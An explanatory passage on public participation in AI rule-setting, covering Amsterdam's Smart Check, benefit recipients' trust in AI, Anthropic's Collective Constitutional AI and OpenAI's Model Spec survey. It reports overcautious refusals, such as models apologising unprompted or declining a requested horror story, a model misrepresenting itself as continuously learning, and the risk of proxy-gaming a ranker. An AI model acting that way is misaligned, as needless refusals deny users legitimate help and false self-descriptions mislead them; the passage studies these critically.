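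The Participation Council no longer exists. Amsterdam City Council's *Besluit van de raad van de gemeente Amsterdam tot intrekking* (2024) repealed the ordinance it was based on, following a proposal made in December 2023, a few weeks after Groot Wassink's announcement. There is no evidence that Smart Check was the reason.

### What benefit recipients think of AI decisions

De Koning attributed the council's opposition partly to emotion and the memory of past scandals. Research in other countries suggests that distrust of AI is common among people on benefits. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) describes three surveys of more than 3,200 people in the United States and Britain. Participants chose between waiting longer, for instance eight weeks, for a human to decide a benefit claim and getting a faster AI decision with a 5 to 30 per cent higher risk of wrongful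 rejection. Many would accept slightly less accuracy to save time, but benefit recipients were considerably more reluctant than others.

The researchers also asked each group to predict the other's answers. People who did not receive benefits overestimated how much recipients would trust AI, even when they could earn a bonus for an accurate guess. Recipients predicted the other group's views more accurately. This is a reason to ask applicants what they would accept, since an official who tries to imagine it may get it wrong despite good intentions.

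Surveying the general public is no substitute for asking benefit recipients, because public approval is another proxy that can hide the views of those with most at stake. About 20 per cent of the American sample received benefits. If 60 per cent of the others but only 30 per cent of recipients would accept AI decisions, overall support would be 54 per cent. The system would appear to have majority support, although most of the people it would judge reject it.

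Telling participants that they could appeal to a human administrator raised trust only slightly. Many British participants would have preferred human caseworkers even if AI were equally fast and accurate. A better model or an extra safeguard may therefore do little to persuade people who object to using AI at all, as much of Amsterdam's council did.

Survey respondents made hypothetical choices about an AI that decided claims, whereas Smart Check only selected applications for people to examine. Recipients might object less to this more limited role, or they might object more because Smart Check offered applicants no shorter wait in return for the risk of a mistake.

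## Public input into the rules a chatbot is trained on

A general-purpose chatbot affects hundreds of millions of people in many countries. Unlike the people Amsterdam knew Smart Check would screen, they have no existing council to speak for them. Anthropic and OpenAI have each tried asking about 1,000 members of the public how a chatbot should behave and using the answers to write or revise its rules.

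Voting on a chatbot's rules can reveal wishes that thumbs-up ratings miss. For example, someone who enjoys flattery might give flattering answers a thumbs-up but still vote for a rule requiring honesty. Whether the chatbot then behaves as the voters intended depends on how developers train it on the rule.

### How written principles become a training signal

Anthropic's method is called *Constitutional AI*. The constitution is a list of principles in plain English, most of which begin "Choose the response that…". The developers collect prompts, including many harmful requests, and the chatbot writes two answers to each. A grader, also a language model, picks the answer that better fits a given principle. For example, if a user asks how to read a partner's private messages and the principle is to invade privacy as little as possible, the grader should pick an answer that gives no instructions.

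The grading model's decisions, together with human ratings of helpfulness, train a reward model called a preference model. Reinforcement learning then trains the chatbot to score highly on the preference model, as in RLHF. The principles state part of the intended goal, but the preference model doesn't learn from them directly, so the proxy is the grading model's interpretation of the principles.

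The developers also decide how much weight to give the principles. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), a post about its experiment with public input, describes early models that answered the message "hey" by apologising for inappropriate and harmful remarks they had not made. The preference model had been trained on too much data about harmlessness, and the developers corrected this by giving that data less weight, without changing the principles.

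### How 1,002 Americans chose principles

Anthropic ran the experiment with the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that had already run public consultations on AI. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) gives the full account. The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults through a survey company and matched the sample to the US population by age, gender, income and region, but not by race, which the company's tools did not record. They accepted only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because participants in pilot studies without this filter had often submitted confused or irrelevant statements. In March 2023, about 42 per cent of Americans had not heard of ChatGPT, so the filter excluded many people whom chatbots might still affect.

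Participants used Polis, an online platform that shows people short statements about an issue. They could agree, disagree or pass, and after 30 votes they could add statements of their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, an average of 34 votes per participant.

The Collective Intelligence Project then removed statements that were duplicates, nonsense, hateful, irrelevant or technically infeasible, leaving 275. One rejected statement was that the AI should report illegal activity, which changing the constitution could not enable it to do. Another would have barred people with criminal records from using the AI. Participants could therefore influence how the chatbot answered, but not who could use it or what else it could do.

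To choose among the remaining statements, the researchers used a measure called *group-aware consensus*. Polis sorts participants into groups by how they vote, and here it found two, with about two-thirds of the participants in group A and one-third in group B. A statement's score is

consensus = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

Multiplying the shares makes it hard for a statement to succeed if either group dislikes it, as some invented examples show.

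| Agreement in group A | Agreement in group B | Agreement overall | Consensus score | Above the cut-off of 0.723? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.74 | Yes |
| 100% | 73% | 90% | 0.73 | Yes |
| 95% | 50% | 79% | 0.48 | No |

The researchers set the cut-off to match the length of Anthropic's own constitution, not by judging how much agreement is enough. That constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, and they took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95, because they didn't know how the training would work with a much longer text. The median statement scored 0.70 and just missed the cut. Differences of opinion were fairly small, and most statements had a clear majority for or against them.

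Finally, the researchers merged similar statements and turned them into instructions, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". The resulting constitution had 75 principles, compared with 58 in Anthropic's. Merging kept an idea from counting more than once when several people submitted it, but it also removed a sign of how much people cared about it. Anthropic's constitution was allowed to repeat ideas, and it uses the word "harmless" six times. Anthropic says it is not sure that merging was the right choice.

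### Where the public and Anthropic differed

The researchers estimated that about half the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped. Some of this overlap came from the set-up, because the researchers had started the vote with 21 statements of their own as examples, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's constitution. Five of those seven reappear almost unchanged among the public principles, including the ones against torture and threats. The public evidently agreed with these five but might not have proposed them.

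The public principles emphasise objectivity and presenting all sides of a question more than Anthropic's constitution does. Under them, the chatbot should also be accessible and adaptable to people with disabilities, which Anthropic's constitution did not specifically mention. More than half of the public principles encourage good behaviour, whereas Anthropic's more often discourage bad behaviour.

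Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) includes both the public list of principles and Anthropic's own, so anyone can check what the public list leaves out. The public list has no equivalent of Anthropic's four principles about not offending or harming people from non-Western or less wealthy cultures, although one of the researchers' initial statements asked for respect for non-Western perspectives. It also has nothing about medical advice or suitability for children.

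### Comparing the two chatbots

Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's, which they call the standard constitution. They kept everything else the same, including the prompts, the human feedback and the random seeds. They also tested Claude Instant 1.2, a commercial model of the same size, to check that their training had worked.

| Test | Public model | Standard model | Claude Instant 1.2 |
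|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% | 73.2% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% | 86.4% |
| Helpfulness (Elo) | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 | 0 |
| Harmlessness (Elo) | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 | 0 |

Elo scores, which come from chess, convert the results of paired comparisons into ratings. Paid raters talked to two models at once and chose the better answer at each turn. The public and standard models were about equally capable and helpful. The standard model led by 22 points in harmlessness, so raters would prefer it in about 53 of 100 comparisons. The 2024 paper reports this difference as only just statistically significant, while Anthropic's 2023 post reported no significant difference. Public input therefore lowered performance on these tests little or not at all.

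The researchers measured social bias with BBQ, which tests whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question about people doesn't give enough information to answer it. The public model was less biased than the standard one on all nine dimensions tested, especially disability. The disability result fits the public principle on accessibility, though Anthropic describes the overall difference in bias as small. A model can also do well on such questions by declining to answer more often, and the public model did decline political questions more often.

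Those refusals also affected a test that compared the models' answers to opinion polls with the answers of Americans of different political views. The public model resembled every political group less than the standard model did, by 2 to 3 percentage points. The public had asked for impartiality, so it probably wanted this result, even though a score for resemblance to public opinion would have counted it as a failure.

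None of the tests measured whether either model followed its constitution. The raters were not the people who had voted, so the experiment also does not show whether the participants would have preferred the chatbot trained on their principles. The researchers trained both models with the same harmful prompts, which Anthropic later called "likely a mistake" because some public principles were not relevant to those prompts. A principle about accessibility or creativity can have little effect if few prompts give the grader a reason to apply it.

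### OpenAI's survey about its Model Spec

OpenAI writes its rules for chatbots in a document called the *Model Spec*. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), it reported that pilot studies with around 1,000 people had led to some changes. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a further survey, published that August, of roughly 1,000 people who lived in 19 countries and came originally from more than 50. About a third lived in the United States, and all had to be able to read English.

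OpenAI asked people to judge possible chatbot answers rather than propose or vote on rules. Each participant read between 5 and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four answers to each and explained the ranking. OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, its set of rules, and looked for differences between the two sets of rankings.

The participants agreed with this ranker about 80 per cent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, expressing uncertainty, fairness and objectivity. The main disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

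The 80 per cent figure measures agreement with one model's reading of the Spec. OpenAI says, for example, that the rule that the model should generally fulfil requests "from any point on the opinion spectrum" could lead to quite different rankings. The ranking model had also been trained on human preference data before it was given the Spec, so some of the agreement may reflect that training rather than the rules.

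OpenAI tried two ways of turning the disagreements into new rules. In one, a model proposed changes to the Spec and kept those that brought the ranker closer to the public's rankings. This is quick, but it makes agreement with the ranker a target, so a change could raise agreement by suiting the ranker's quirks. In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a model checked whether participants' explanations supported them. The researcher noticed that participants cared about indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed.

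Company staff then decided which proposals to accept. According to a news summary, LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), OpenAI changed its guidelines on political content but declined proposals to allow tailored political content and erotica for consenting adults. It declined them partly because of harms that individual participants could not see. Someone who ranks four answers to a political question is not considering what would happen if a campaign sent a million tailored messages. Participants who judged erotica were not asked to weigh children's safety or emotional reliance on the chatbot.

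These are sensible reasons to look beyond the rankings, and they fit the finding that users' ratings of a social media feed miss its effects on other people. But OpenAI could have told the participants about those risks and asked them again. It also did not show them the final proposals, and it acknowledges that it may have misinterpreted them. When it published the results, it had not yet made the accepted changes to the Spec, so it could not report whether they had affected its chatbots.

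In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI says it is investing in collective alignment to help keep humanity in control of how AI behaves. The process gives the public less control than this suggests, because OpenAI chooses the prompts and makes the final decisions.

### Who interprets the words

Some of the public principles leave the grader to decide almost entirely what makes a response good. Under one, the grader picks the response with "the most good qualities", and under another, the most "worthwhile" one. Even when a principle is clear, an answer can fit its wording without serving its purpose.

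One of the public's principles favours responses that show "learning from mistakes and improvement". When the researchers asked the public model whether it could learn new things, it replied that it was continuously learning and that more data made it smarter. The standard model replied that its knowledge came from its initial training and did not change with new experiences. Huang and colleagues present the public model's answer as agreement with the principle. But claiming to improve does not make a chatbot improve, and the claim misleads users about how it works. Sounding like a good learner is a superficial sign of success here, and it conflicts with the public's repeated requests for truthfulness.

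The researchers also asked whether the public model agreed with a principle against giving information without high confidence in it. The model replied that accuracy should be a high priority, but that withholding or qualifying information because of low confidence could limit transparency. The researchers again counted this as agreement, although the second half of the answer is an argument against the principle. When asked for a "very scary story about death", the standard model told one but the public model refused, apparently because its constitution included an instruction to choose the least scary response.

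Two of the researchers wrote such prompts to draw out differences, so the examples do not show how common these misreadings are. *C3AI* (2025), a study of constitutions for AI, noted that nobody had yet investigated how far a model trained this way follows a specific principle.

Principles can also conflict, and the experiment left the model to resolve the conflict. Suppose that 15 principles bear on whether to tell a user that he was wrong in a quarrel, with six favouring a candid answer and nine a soothing one. If the developers apply each principle equally often and the grader interprets them all correctly, the soothing answer wins 60 per cent of the comparisons, so the preference model will learn to score it higher. But if the developers had merged five of the nine soothing principles into one as duplicates, the candid answer would win six to five and the chatbot's advice would change,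 even though the public's votes were the same.

Defenders of the method can reply that written principles make such faults easier to find. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the public can understand and debate a constitution more easily than the opaque choices of individual raters. The refused horror story supports this, because a reader can trace the refusal to a likely cause and suggest an exception for people who ask for horror. With an ordinary reward model, nobody could point to the rule responsible. But someone still has to look for the fault, and the developers have to correct it.

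Although a model interpreted the constitution, changing only that text still changed the chatbot's behaviour, often in the direction the public wanted. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the model trained on the public's constitution explained why it was real, while the standard model said it had no view.

Combining the two companies' methods could offset the weaknesses of each. Anthropic asked people for rules and left a model to apply them to cases, while OpenAI asked about cases and had models and staff infer the rules. In a combined method, participants could propose a rule, see how a model applies it to several cases, and revise it. The food charity did something similar when it let participants inspect the models built from their choices. Huang and colleagues recommend giving people examples of model behaviour and more opportunity to discuss them, though this would take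 longer than a survey of about 34 votes per person.

### What broad agreement leaves out

Rules chosen for their popularity may not protect the people who most need protection. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* describes the public process as a kind of majority rule. That description is slightly unfair, because the consensus score is stricter than a majority vote. In the earlier table, a statement with 79 per cent support failed because only half of group B agreed with it.

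But the score protects only the groups that Polis finds, not a minority whose members are spread across both. Suppose a rule would harm 5 per cent of the people in each group, all of whom reject it, while everyone else agrees with it. The rule scores 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.90 and easily passes. An evenly spread minority could block it only by making up about 15 per cent of each group.

The score is even less help to a minority that needs a rule of its own. If the same 5 per cent all want a statement included and 80 per cent of other people agree, support in each group is 81 per cent and the score is 0.66, which is below the cut-off even though hardly anyone may object. Requiring high consensus helps avoid divisive rules, but it can also exclude protections that a few people need and most would accept.

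The accessibility principle is evidence that voting does not always neglect minorities. Many participants without disabilities must have supported it, and the public model showed a particularly large reduction in disability bias. Minorities that attract less sympathy may do worse. One of the researchers' initial statements was that the AI should prioritise the needs of marginalised communities, but the final list contains no such principle. The paper does not give that statement's score, and people may have rejected prioritising these communities while supporting equal treatment, which several public principles require.

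The researchers chose not to break the votes down by demographic group, to protect privacy and to avoid claiming to speak for particular groups. This was a reasonable precaution, but readers cannot tell from the published analysis whether the people most exposed to a harm voted differently from everyone else.

A different selection rule could keep more of what minorities want. Huang and colleagues considered keeping every statement and weighting each one in training by its level of agreement. The statement with a score of 0.66 would then have some influence. But this would also keep divisive statements, including contradictory ones. The actual process excluded both a statement that put the common good above individual rights and one that put individual liberty above collective welfare. Leaving both out avoids taking sides in the rules, but the chatbot will still have to answer questions on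 which the two conflict.

Another option is to consult the people affected by a particular harm about the rules that concern it, and to require a public reason for rejecting their advice. Disabled users, for instance, could test how well the accessibility principle works in the answers they receive. They could report that the chatbot had misunderstood them without having to win a majority vote.

### Whose goals a general-purpose chatbot should serve

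A better selection rule would still leave open who should take part. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) argues that alignment is always a matter of degree and relative to particular people. He distinguishes three sources of misalignment: a proxy that doesn't match the goal, people's lack of information about what the system is doing, and differences between the people whose goals could count. Fixing one can leave the others unchanged or make them worse. For example, including more people can make the objective harder to specify.

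He uses "principals" to mean both the people a system acts for and the people it affects. He distinguishes "shareholders", who build, deploy, regulate or use a system, from "stakeholders", who feel its effects. Users are therefore shareholders, while someone a user is quarrelling with is a stakeholder.

LaCroix expects alignment to become harder as systems become more general, spread to more settings and affect more varied people. He contrasts such systems with AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, which has a narrow task and relatively few people with a direct stake in how it works. He presents this as a structural claim rather than a theorem, and the two public-input projects give it some support. Participants agreed most readily on broad qualities such as honesty and fairness. OpenAI found more disagreement about political and sexual content, where rules have to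 be specific about what the chatbot will do.

He argues that values everyone shares are too abstract to guide a system, and that averaging people's preferences hides legitimate differences between them. Neither project could solve this with a sample of 1,000. Anthropic's participants were all American, and OpenAI's all read English. Their answers can still improve on the views of a small group of employees, provided that the company does not present them as the views of humanity. Huang and colleagues do not claim that their participants represent even the American public's will.

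People may not need to agree on the rules if they accept the process that produced them as fair. Huang and colleagues partly rely on this idea, since every participant in Anthropic's experiment had an equal chance to vote and propose statements. LaCroix replies that a fair process can reduce conflict over authority, but cannot make a proxy accurate or let people see how a system works. He also doubts that the process can be fully fair when some participants have much more power and information than others. In Anthropic's experiment, the organisers still chose who could vote, which statements stayed in, how many ideas to keep and how much the principles counted in training.

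OpenAI suggests that future work could define several sets of default behaviour, each reflecting a different perspective. This would suit disagreements about tone or graphic detail in stories, because the person who chooses the setting also reads the answer. It would not settle the dispute over tailored political messages, because a campaign could choose the permissive setting and the voters who received its messages would have had no say.
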